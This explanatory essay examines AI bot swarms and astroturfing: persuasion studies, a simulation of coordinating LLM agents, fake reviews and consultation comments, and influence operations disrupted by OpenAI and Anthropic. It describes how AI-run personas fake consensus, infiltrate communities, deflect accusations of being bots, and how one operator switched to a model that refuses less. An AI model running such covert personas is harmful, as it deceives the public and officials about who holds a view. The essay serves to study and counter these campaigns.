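Participants in the survey experiments had agreed to a conversation, were paid for it and heard from nobody else during it. But a resident who sees Carol's comment may read only half of it, and the comment above or below may contradict her. The 200-word message in the Science study moved people by about 7 points, but they had to read it, and it was several times as long as a typical comment. Carol's reply about the lorries contains one or two claims, compared with 12 in a whole conversation limited to human length and 37 in one without that limit.

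She is also writing mainly for bystanders. The experiments measured the opinion of the person talking to the chatbot, and the Zurich researchers counted deltas from the person who had opened the thread. Neither method measures the effect on the hundreds of people who read an exchange without joining in. These readers may be easier to persuade than the worried parent, who has a reason to resist, or they may pay too little attention to be persuaded at all.

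Pretending to be human may add less persuasive power than expected. Chen and colleagues had Claude claim to be a person in half of the chatbot conversations in their first experiment, and it was no more persuasive than when it said it was an AI. Participants knew they were in a study, though, and may have trusted both versions more than they would trust a stranger online. Carol's disguise probably matters more for getting people to read her comment and for making her look like one of many local supporters.

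The finding about accuracy should carry over better. In the contest with experts, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and runs the chatbot. A covert operator has little reason to check facts. But in a public thread, a neighbour who knows the road can correct Carol, which nobody could do in a private chat.

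A small effect could still be worth the firm's money, because Carol reaches the newspaper's readers for free. Suppose her comment reaches 3,000 of them and raises support for the bypass by a tenth of a percentage point, a figure chosen only for illustration. That would be three people persuaded, and if the comment costs 20 cents, about 7 cents per person, compared with $7 for advertising. But to persuade three thousand people, Carol would need a thousand threads like this one, and a small town doesn't have that many.

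## How bots imitate a crowd of supporters

The construction firm can have forty accounts comment on one post instead of sending Carol to a thousand threads. No single comment then needs to change anyone's mind. A resident who scrolls past twenty supporters may conclude that the town wants the bypass. The platform may show the busy thread to more people, and a councillor may decide that opposing the road would lose votes. Researchers use the term "synthetic consensus" for the false impression, created by coordinated accounts, that many people agree.

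### Why a crowd counts as evidence

The members of a fake crowd have to seem unrelated, and a language model can produce varied personas at little cost. Beside Carol there might be a courier who loses half an hour a day in traffic, a café owner who wants fewer lorries outside, and a student who normally distrusts developers. They can also stage a discussion in which the student objects to the cost, the courier answers, and the student is persuaded, while other accounts like the posts.

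Residents have a sound reason to take notice of numbers. Suppose a neighbour is r times as likely to support the bypass if it would help the town as if it wouldn't. If n neighbours who made up their minds separately all support it, the odds that it would help become:

odds after = odds before × rⁿ

If r is only 1.2, ten independent supporters multiply the odds by about 6.2, so a reader who began at 50% should move to about 86%. But if the firm wrote all ten comments, it would have written them whatever the road's merits, so they shouldn't change the odds. The reader's mistake is to count one source as ten. That mistake depends on the ten accounts looking like separate people, and better arguments would hardly add to it.

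Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that a crowd's judgement can be better than an expert's only if its members judge independently. They warn that one operator speaking through thousands of accounts removes that independence.

### The argument about AI swarms

A *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content, and they adapt to people's reactions in real time. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

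Such a swarm would first map a social network and join its communities, using the slang and references of each. It would then plant the same claim in communities that seldom talk to one another and use likes to make it look popular. People in each community would see apparent strangers, perhaps even political opponents, agreeing. They would shift their views toward what seemed to be the norm, and some would repeat the claim from their own accounts, spreading it further.

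Schroeder and colleagues describe several harms that bot swarms could cause. Swarms could harass a politician or journalist until the target withdraws from public life. People who learn that much of what they read is artificial could retreat into private groups, or pay attention only to celebrities and verified accounts. In the extreme case, a coordinated effort to cast doubt on courts or electoral commissions could make it acceptable to postpone an election. The researchers call these harms "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts. They also mention developments that could reduce the harms, such as greater reliance on accountable news outlets.

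The steps rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Step in the argument | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Models write persuasive text and stay in character | Experiments, with paid participants or with a model as judge |
| Agents coordinate without a person directing each one | Simulation |
| Fake accounts join a community and win followers | Simulation |
| People move towards a group that seems to agree | Experiments, mostly on small groups or simple choices |
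| A swarm changes political opinion across a population | Forecast |
| Manufactured doubt leads to postponed elections | Forecast |

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, but the article cites no study for its statement that people follow their peers' norms more than evidence. Elsewhere, it cites one relevant experiment from 2018, in which Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a pictured face, then added participants instructed to push a different name. Once these made up about a quarter of a group, the others generally switched. But the participants earned money by matching one another, so they had a financial reason to switch that residents discussing a road with their neighbours don't have.

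In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some comments on a news site a single positive vote and others a single negative one. The next reader was 32% more likely to add a positive vote to the comments that had been given one, and those comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Users corrected the fake negative votes but not the fake positive ones. This is good evidence that a little fake approval attracts real approval, though the researchers measured the ratings of comments, not readers' opinions on the subjects discussed.

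*Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, by Tianqi Song and colleagues, measured how people's opinions changed after they discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. The researchers kept the content of the conversation the same. Participants felt more pressure from several agents and moved further towards the agents' position. The number of speakers therefore had an effect separate from the arguments, even though participants knew they were talking to software. The effect might be stronger when the speakers appear to be neighbours, or weaker because a resident can ignore a thread more easily than a group that is waiting for an answer.

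### A simulation with fifty agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the coordination step. It simulated a small version of X with 50 accounts, all run by the same downloadable model, Llama 3.3. Ten accounts had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 accounts played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 accounts shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

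In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw a feed and decided whether to post, comment, re-share, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers compared three arrangements and ran each three times. In the simplest, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

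| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

When the bots planned together, the campaign got about 59% more re-shares than when they only shared a goal, but it didn't get more comments or reach a more varied audience. Agents that already shared the campaign's politics adopted its hashtag quickly, over 80% of them after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts. Opponents needed more exposure. Orlando and colleagues note that using the hashtag didn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign.

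The researchers conclude that agents coordinate almost as well when they only know who their teammates are as when they plan together. However, some of this teamwork may come from the agents' instructions. The main text says that the agents received no guidelines for coordinating, but an appendix says that the prompt naming their teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination". Even among agents that knew only the goal, 82% of re-shares were of teammates' posts, probably because those posts contained the hashtag they had all been told to spread.

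Orlando and colleagues list the small network, the single model, the single hashtag and the three repetitions as limits. Another limit is that the campaign controlled a fifth of all accounts. Forty bots might reach that share in a local newspaper's comment thread, but they are unlikely to reach it in a national debate. The campaign agents also wrote far more similarly to one another than the ordinary agents did, whereas Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their content. The study can't show whether the simulated users resemble real ones, because no people took part.

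### Fake reviews and product recommendations

Online shops provide better evidence that a fake crowd can change what real people do. Shoppers rarely read every review, so they use the average rating and the number of reviews to judge what other customers experienced. The shop's software also uses both figures in deciding which products to show first.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited fake reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly when sellers bought reviews. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the manipulation on sales, and found that it was large. When sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that some customers had felt misled. People wrote these reviews for payment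 or free goods, and a language model would make such reviews cheaper to produce.

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the maker of an AI writing tool. It alleged that some subscribers had used the tool to generate tens of thousands of reviews, with details unrelated to what they had typed in. These were drafts, and nobody showed how many were posted on a shop's website. The commission withdrew its order against the company in December 2025, after deciding that the complaint didn't meet the legal requirements. A separate rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024.

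Forum posts in which a bot poses as a hobbyist and casually mentions a product are harder to study because there is no rating to track. Marcus and colleagues point to a start-up, backed by a large venture capital firm, that advertises control over thousands of social media accounts. The investment suggests that the firm expects the start-up to find customers, but the advertisement doesn't show that forum members believe the posts. The motive is clearer than in politics because a company can compare its sales before and after a campaign.

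### Comments and letters to officials

Public consultations are the clearest target for astroturfing. Governments often have to ask for the public's views before they make a rule, and officials have undertaken to read the comments they receive, so a campaign doesn't have to find an audience. The comments don't have to convince officials of anything if there are enough of them to look like public opinion.

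An operator can sign letters with the names of invented citizens, or of real people, living or dead, who never agreed. Both practices deceive officials about how many people hold a view. A resident who sends a letter that software wrote at their request does not mislead officials about that number, although the organisation that supplied the software may still be hiding who paid for it. Planning Magazine describes a harder case from Britain, where an AI service lets a citizen register an objection to housing and then sends it to every project under review. The citizen is real and the opinion is probably sincere, but a planner can no longer tell how much that person cares about any one site.

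The largest known case came before language models were good enough to help. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a pro-repeal campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 49 cents each. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes comments in the names of invented and dead people. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million comments, in favour of net neutrality, under made-up names.

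Much of this text was crude. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that software had generated from one template by swapping synonyms within the same sentences. A language model removes this telltale pattern, but it doesn't obviously increase the volume, since one student with a simple program had already submitted millions of comments.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for those written by people. Legislators' offices evidently took most of GPT-3's emails for ordinary mail, though a reply doesn't show that a legislator reconsidered anything. The result is now mainly of historical interest because current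 models write much better letters.

### Suspected AI campaigns since 2023

News reports have since described several comment campaigns as "AI", not always with good reason. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the British government's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that if officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the suspected bots, 79.6% supported them.

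The study doesn't identify the technology behind the flagged responses, which the Guardian attributed to AI bots. Every flagged response contained only multiple-choice answers, with no written text. Nearly all answered just three questions, while *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* counts 71 in the consultation. An ordinary script could have submitted these responses. The researchers couldn't identify the sender. They also couldn't check the department's classification because the department withheld the underlying data.

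A campaign in Southern California is a better candidate for AI-written text. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails had opposed the rules, and agency insiders said an item usually attracts fewer than half a dozen comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology, traced the emails to a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign and didn't answer questions about who had paid for it.

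The evidence is less definite than the headline. The investigation couldn't establish how the campaign used AI, and the company denies that it fabricated messages or sent any without consent. Its chief executive said it contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If his account is right, about one in 25 of them sent an email, and the senders were real people using a writing aid. But when the agency's security team contacted a small sample of senders, only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the letters. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, reached four more, who all denied writing. The seven denials mean that some of the 20,000 letters were probably false, but nine people are too few to estimate what share.

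No one can say that the emails decided the vote. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But the board split 7–5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie, and even a small influence could have mattered.

A much smaller campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, which was considering when to start phasing out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the regulator at least 85 letters. The Bay Area Council, a business association, had paid the company. Chevron gave the association about $150,000 in the same period, but the association wouldn't say what the money was for. Planning Magazine mentions allegations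 that the letters used the names of residents who had never commented. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

The regulator's staff recommended a year's delay. The Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances* records that on 4 November 2026 the board postponed the rule for home water heaters to January 2028 and exempted some low-income owners. Here too, many people were worried about costs, and the letters may have changed nothing. But one person could write 85 letters in a week, and a local body that seldom hears from the public may still take them as a sign of widespread concern, which is all the bypass campaign would need.

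Stolen names are also still used where nobody has shown that AI was involved. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a US retirement savings rule, some of which were in the names of dead people.

### Ignoring the numbers, and who pays for it

Officials can defeat a fake crowd by ignoring how many comments it sends. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments for the US government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the main law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive. Agencies should instead consider the substance of each distinct argument, so a million copies of a letter should count the same as one. A huge total can also hide the few comments that would improve a rule. The British health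 department achieved a similar result by removing the suspected bots, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

Totals can mislead even without fake letters. In July 2026 the official counter for a proposed US rule on research grants showed 496,769 comments (McKenzie, 2026). *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the counter is easy to inflate and that the true number was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments the government had published. Tech Policy Press, by contrast, treated over 200,000 further comments as received but unpublished. Its analysis of about 51,000 published comments was more informative than either total. About 94% opposed the rule, and only about one in eight of those came from a form-letter campaign, while support for the rule was almost entirely organised.

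Reading for substance gets harder when every letter is different. An agency can set aside a million identical letters in an afternoon, but one person would need about four months to read 20,000 distinct letters at two minutes each. Officials could have a model sort them, but it might miss the one letter with a new fact in it. Elected boards and legislators have good reason to consider how many letters they receive, because they also want to know how many voters care about an issue.

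Much of the burden of these defences falls on genuine participants. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. When officials discard form letters, they discard the real opinions of the people who signed them. Organisations that can afford lawyers and economists lose little, because their submissions contain the detail that officials look for.

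Real supporters can also be wrongly suspected of being fake. An EU consultation on taxing vapes drew 18,480 responses, and the writer Rutger Bregman dismissed the citizens behind them as corporate sock puppets. An opinion piece in The Critic objected that tens of millions of people would pay the tax, that a professional bot operation would have produced far more responses, and that a 2018 consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million without any conspiracy. But a low number of responses doesn't prove that the respondents were either independent or fake.

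The same problem would arise with the bypass. If the council discovers that Carol and the thirty-nine others are bots and disregards all online comments, the firm can still ask for a meeting, but the parent who worried about lorries outside the school may have no other way to be heard.

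## What exposed campaigns used bots for

Investigators who expose a real campaign can seldom find out whether it changed anyone's mind, so they usually report how far it spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure spread with the scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts campaigns into six categories by how many platforms and communities the material reaches and who repeats it. The table applies the scale to the construction firm's bypass campaign.

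| Category | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Forty fake accounts agree with one another in a Facebook group |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Drivers' and parents' groups on Facebook both share Carol's comment |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Both groups also share it on X and Instagram |
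| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | The local newspaper quotes Carol as a resident |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it | A candidate for mayor tells her story about the lorries |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The council approves the road because of the comments |

Investigators can apply the scale without a platform's private data, which makes campaigns easier to compare. But a high category doesn't mean that many people changed their minds, or that bots spread the message. Even if everyone ignores Carol, the campaign reaches Category Four if the firm gets a flattering article into the newspaper. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and has limits for others. For example, a campaign to frighten one dissident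 into silence only needs to reach that person.

### Two early networks on X

The cryptocurrency bots that posted ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 belonged to a network called fox8, after one of the websites it promoted. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter, now X, for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. They checked 100 of these, and about three-quarters seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, as did 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts overall. The network may have had more members, because the search could only find accounts that had posted the phrase.

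On average, 36% of a bot's posts were replies, 38% were reposts and 26% were original posts. The bots replied to outsiders and sometimes to one another. Of the 1,205 posts that revealed the use of ChatGPT, 148 contained a message that it couldn't do the task, for example because it couldn't look up a particular tweet. The operator's software had evidently requested a reply without supplying the tweet. Yang and Menczer suspect that one set of probabilities determined how often each bot posted, replied or reposted, so ChatGPT probably supplied only the words. They didn't measure how many people saw the posts. The average bot had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other bots in the network.

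In September 2024, Linvill and Warren of Clemson University described a network of conservative personas that had posted more than 130,000 replies since January. Many replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary fans. The political ones sometimes took sides among Republicans. More than 1,200 posts concerned Ohio's Republican Senate primary, in which the candidate the network supported lost.

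The operator began with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to one whose developer had adjusted it to refuse fewer requests. Linvill and Warren couldn't identify the operator. They thought the network involved too much work for a lone enthusiast. They also thought the campaign was probably American, because a foreign state would be unlikely to choose such targets.

By mid-September the network had received 5,584 likes and reposts, or about one for every 23 posts. A typical post still got several dozen views, because people reading the original thread came across it. If the average was 30, the network collected about four million views in eight months, though some may have come from bots. The accounts never wrote back when someone answered them. Linvill and Warren compare their replies to campaign yard signs, which show support to people passing by.

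### A model that decided when to comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire business, which Anthropic banned that year, that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a political persona. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a stranger's post. It also wrote the comments, in the persona's language, and instructions for image generators.

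According to The Hacker News (2025), the operators kept a structured record of each persona's traits and past activity. The business therefore had working versions of the memory and the rules for choosing actions, both of which Olejnik described but didn't build. It used them for at least four campaigns, with messages that included praise for the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, support for politicians in Kenya and arguments about energy security for European readers.

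Anthropic reported that the bot accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This probably counts the bots' own actions, since liking a stranger's post is engagement even if the stranger doesn't notice. None of the content went viral, but that doesn't show that the campaigns failed, because the operator seems to have preferred long-lasting accounts with moderate opinions. Without a viral post, though, the published figures give little indication of how many people read the comments, and they don't show how many agreed.

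### Comments by the batch

Most of the later cases are simpler. Someone asks a model for a batch of comments, and fake accounts post them.

In June 2025, OpenAI described a Philippine marketing company that promoted President Bongbong Marcos by trying to flood the comment sections under news reports on Facebook. The company used ChatGPT to analyse political posts, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. It generated several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but the report received about 23,000, so the company supplied a few per cent at most. All of the campaign's comments that OpenAI found had fewer than ten likes, shares or replies.

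Fake comments stand out more under an operation's own posts, where few other people comment. The Chinese network that staged whole discussions with ChatGPT also attacked the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch with a fabricated sexual allegation in a TikTok video. The network generated 220 comments about the video, and TikTok displayed 199 comments on it, so most of the visible comments were probably fake. OpenAI placed this operation at the low end of Category Three, but only on the assumption that the likes and views were real.

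The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, commented on its own articles and on other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces the campaign's ChatGPT users to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan had links to a business that did such work for hire. Some users produced news articles, which appeared on Facebook pages posing as Argentine outlets. Others generated comments praising Rudnev or criticising the courts, which fake accounts posted beneath the articles.

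Rolling Stone's Argentine edition published an unflattering article about Rudnev. The campaign's accounts complained about the article under the magazine's music posts, and someone replied "eh????" to one of the complaints.

One set of instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the person running them to send daily progress reports. So even with a model writing the comments, the campaign needed people to manage the accounts and report to whoever was paying. The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts received fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI still rated the campaign at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles, not because of anything the fake commenters did.

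In September 2026, Anthropic described a similar campaign in Kenya run by one person. The operator told Claude to write posts in batches of exactly 50 that looked like spontaneous remarks by ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found that the political posts hadn't reached any real people and placed the campaign in Category One.

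OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups that generated comments in bulk. The first, probably staff at a Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and its accounts interacted with others that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data.

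OpenAI depends on new data centres and was itself a target, so it has an interest in how the public sees these campaigns. However, it found that most posts had little or no engagement, and it rated the activity Category One, which makes the campaigns look less threatening. In a work report, the first group recommended trustworthy personas with daily lives and accounts that would last for years. The posts OpenAI found were mostly short comments and cartoons on accounts with few followers, which suggests that the group was far from carrying out its plans.

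### Six tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT users who wrote for Rybar's branded accounts and supplied comments to X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. Views of the six tweets ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

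The account with the most views had over 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest had 827. OpenAI concluded that the difference in views was more likely due to follower counts than to the tweets being written by a model. This is plausible, since all six had the same origin, and it fits the earlier finding that reach varies much more than persuasiveness. At the least, the batch shows that a tweet written by a model can reach a large audience, though the account may have gained most of that audience years earlier.

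Six tweets can't establish much more than that. OpenAI gives follower counts for only the two extreme cases, where the larger account had about 700 times as many followers as the smaller one but 2,600 times as many views. The tweets also had different wording, and the operator may have given the best one to the biggest account. Views also depend on when a tweet is posted and who reposts it, and an operator can buy them. OpenAI counted the followers in January 2026, which may have been well after the tweets appeared.

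The comparison also can't show whether the model's writing helped or hurt, because it includes no tweets by people. A proper test would take several hundred tweets, half written by people and half by a model, and assign them at random to a set of accounts, so that the effect of the text could be separated from that of the account.

The same ChatGPT user worked on Rybar's proposals for campaigns in Africa, including one for what looked like an election interference team. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, which is what Rybar hoped to charge or spend, not a record of what anyone paid. The plans included local agents and large public events, so language models would have saved only some of the money. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals. It rated the online operation at the top end of Category Three.

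### China's "cyber special operations" and GoLaxy

The largest operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report came to light because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The status reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams also reportedly ran open-weight models, including China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. The status reports mention using AI to monitor people, build profiles, translate and write content, but OpenAI couldn't confirm how the teams used it.

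In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user returned with a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms. No version of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views, and its most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

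The operators' own figures for the wider effort are no more impressive. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The operators were reporting to their superiors, so they had little reason to understate their success.

These teams also tried to wear down individual critics with insults, false reports to platforms and fake accounts in the critics' names. The status reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, though it found that X had restricted one of the accounts the reports mentioned. Measures of reach don't capture this aim, because someone who receives a thousand hostile replies may stop posting even if the replies get no likes.

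Leaked documents show a more automated system at GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of them in August 2025. According to the documents, the company collected social media data, built psychological profiles and planned to use a language model to write messages tailored to each target and deliver them through realistic personas. It had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

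This is good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do and of some of what it could do. Collecting thousands of profiles takes money and work, which suggests the company was serious about using them. But profiling a senator doesn't show that GoLaxy sent that senator any messages. Goldstein and Benson believe that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while the company denied running a bot network or working on elections. The documents don't identify any American readers who received its messages, or show that its personas held conversations with anyone. An investigator could fill part of this gap by tracing live accounts to the system, as OpenAI did with the hashtag against Takaichi.

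### The campaigns that spread furthest

The operations with the highest ratings relied on news outlets and invented experts more than on bots. Anthropic placed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four. A coordinator in the capital used Claude to write news scripts, staff contracts and posts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The station already broadcast every day, so the material reached listeners. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine influence cases got little or no real engagement, and that the rest reached the most people through state media.

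An influence operation can use an invented expert to reach readers through outlets it doesn't own. One operation published articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four, although most of its Facebook pages had almost no followers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed famous scholars as its experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. They also replied to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. The posts had few views, but Telegram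 channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation in Latin America, which it named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one that combined mass commenting with planted articles. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators controlled a research centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark and employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI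 didn't see them use it to produce campaign content.

These cases show that a Category Four or Five rating for an "AI-enabled" campaign is weak evidence about conversational bots. They don't prove that bots are useless, because the campaigns also differ in other ways. An operator with the money for a research centre may have better contacts and more patience than one who only buys comments.

The ratings also depend on who applies the scale. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no sign of an audience beyond the channels that posted them. OpenAI put the Philippine campaign, which used two platforms and also attracted little attention, in Category Two. A one-category difference between cases rated by different companies may therefore mean very little.

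The table compares the main cases. "Not given" means that the investigators published no figure.

| Campaign and operator | What the model did | Fake accounts | Human labour | Reach | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, unknown operator | Wrote posts and replies | 1,140 | Not given | Not measured | Yang and Menczer |
| US election replies, unknown operator | Wrote replies | At least 686 | Some design of profiles by hand | Several dozen views for a typical post | Linvill and Warren |
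| Influence for hire, commercial operator | Chose actions and wrote comments | Over 100 | Not given | Nothing viral | Anthropic |
| Pro-Marcos comments, Philippine marketing company | Suggested themes and wrote comments | Dozens on TikTok; Facebook not given | Company staff | Category Two | OpenAI |
| Pro-Rudnev campaign, users in several countries | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments | Not given | Managers and hired help | Low Category Four, because of articles | OpenAI |
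| Rybar content farm | Wrote posts, comments and proposals | Not given | Not given | High Category Three | OpenAI |
| "Cyber special operations", Chinese law enforcement | Edited reports; local models reportedly wrote content | Thousands | At least hundreds | Under 0.3% of one unit's posts had over 300 shares or comments | The operators, in reports that OpenAI saw |
| Malaysian election platform, Istanbul technology company | Helped build the platform, rewrote news | About 1,000 | Not given | Category Two | Anthropic |
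| Kenyan political posts, one operator | Wrote batches of 50 | Not given | One person | Category One | Anthropic |
| Data centre and tariff comments, Chinese operators | Wrote comments, made images | Not given | Included a company's social media team | Category One | OpenAI |
| Burke Institute, Russian operators | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Not given | At least two operators | Low Category Three | OpenAI |
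| Dark Clark, Russian operators | Mostly wrote internal reports | Not given | Operators and unwitting researchers | Category Five | OpenAI |

### How few of the bots held a conversation

Exposed campaigns mostly used bots to write comments in batches. The Philippine, Argentine, Kenyan and Rybar campaigns all did this, as did both Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report. When a model writes 50 comments at once, it writes them all before anyone can reply to the first, so this method can create the appearance of many commenters but can't sustain a discussion with outsiders.

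Supervised replies are less common. In these, a person asks the model for an answer to a particular stranger and decides what to do with it. The Burke Institute's replies on Substack probably belong in this group. Anthropic describes a clearer case from espionage, in which an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. The operator ran the conversation but knew no Arabic, so Claude's main role was to draft the messages in the local dialect and translate the answers as they came in.

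Some networks reply automatically but don't converse. The Clemson network answered real posts and then ignored anyone who wrote back, much like the automated Telegram accounts that DFRLab studied. In the bypass thread, such a bot could answer the worried parent's remark about the school but wouldn't reply when the parent asked which road the lorries use now.

Autonomous conversation means that software keeps answering the same person without anyone approving each message. The influence-for-hire business of 2025 may have done this on a small scale. The Hacker News reports that the operators told their bots to respond with humour or sarcasm when people accused the bots of being automated. Following that instruction requires at least a second reply. Anthropic called the use of the model semi-autonomous and published no long exchanges.

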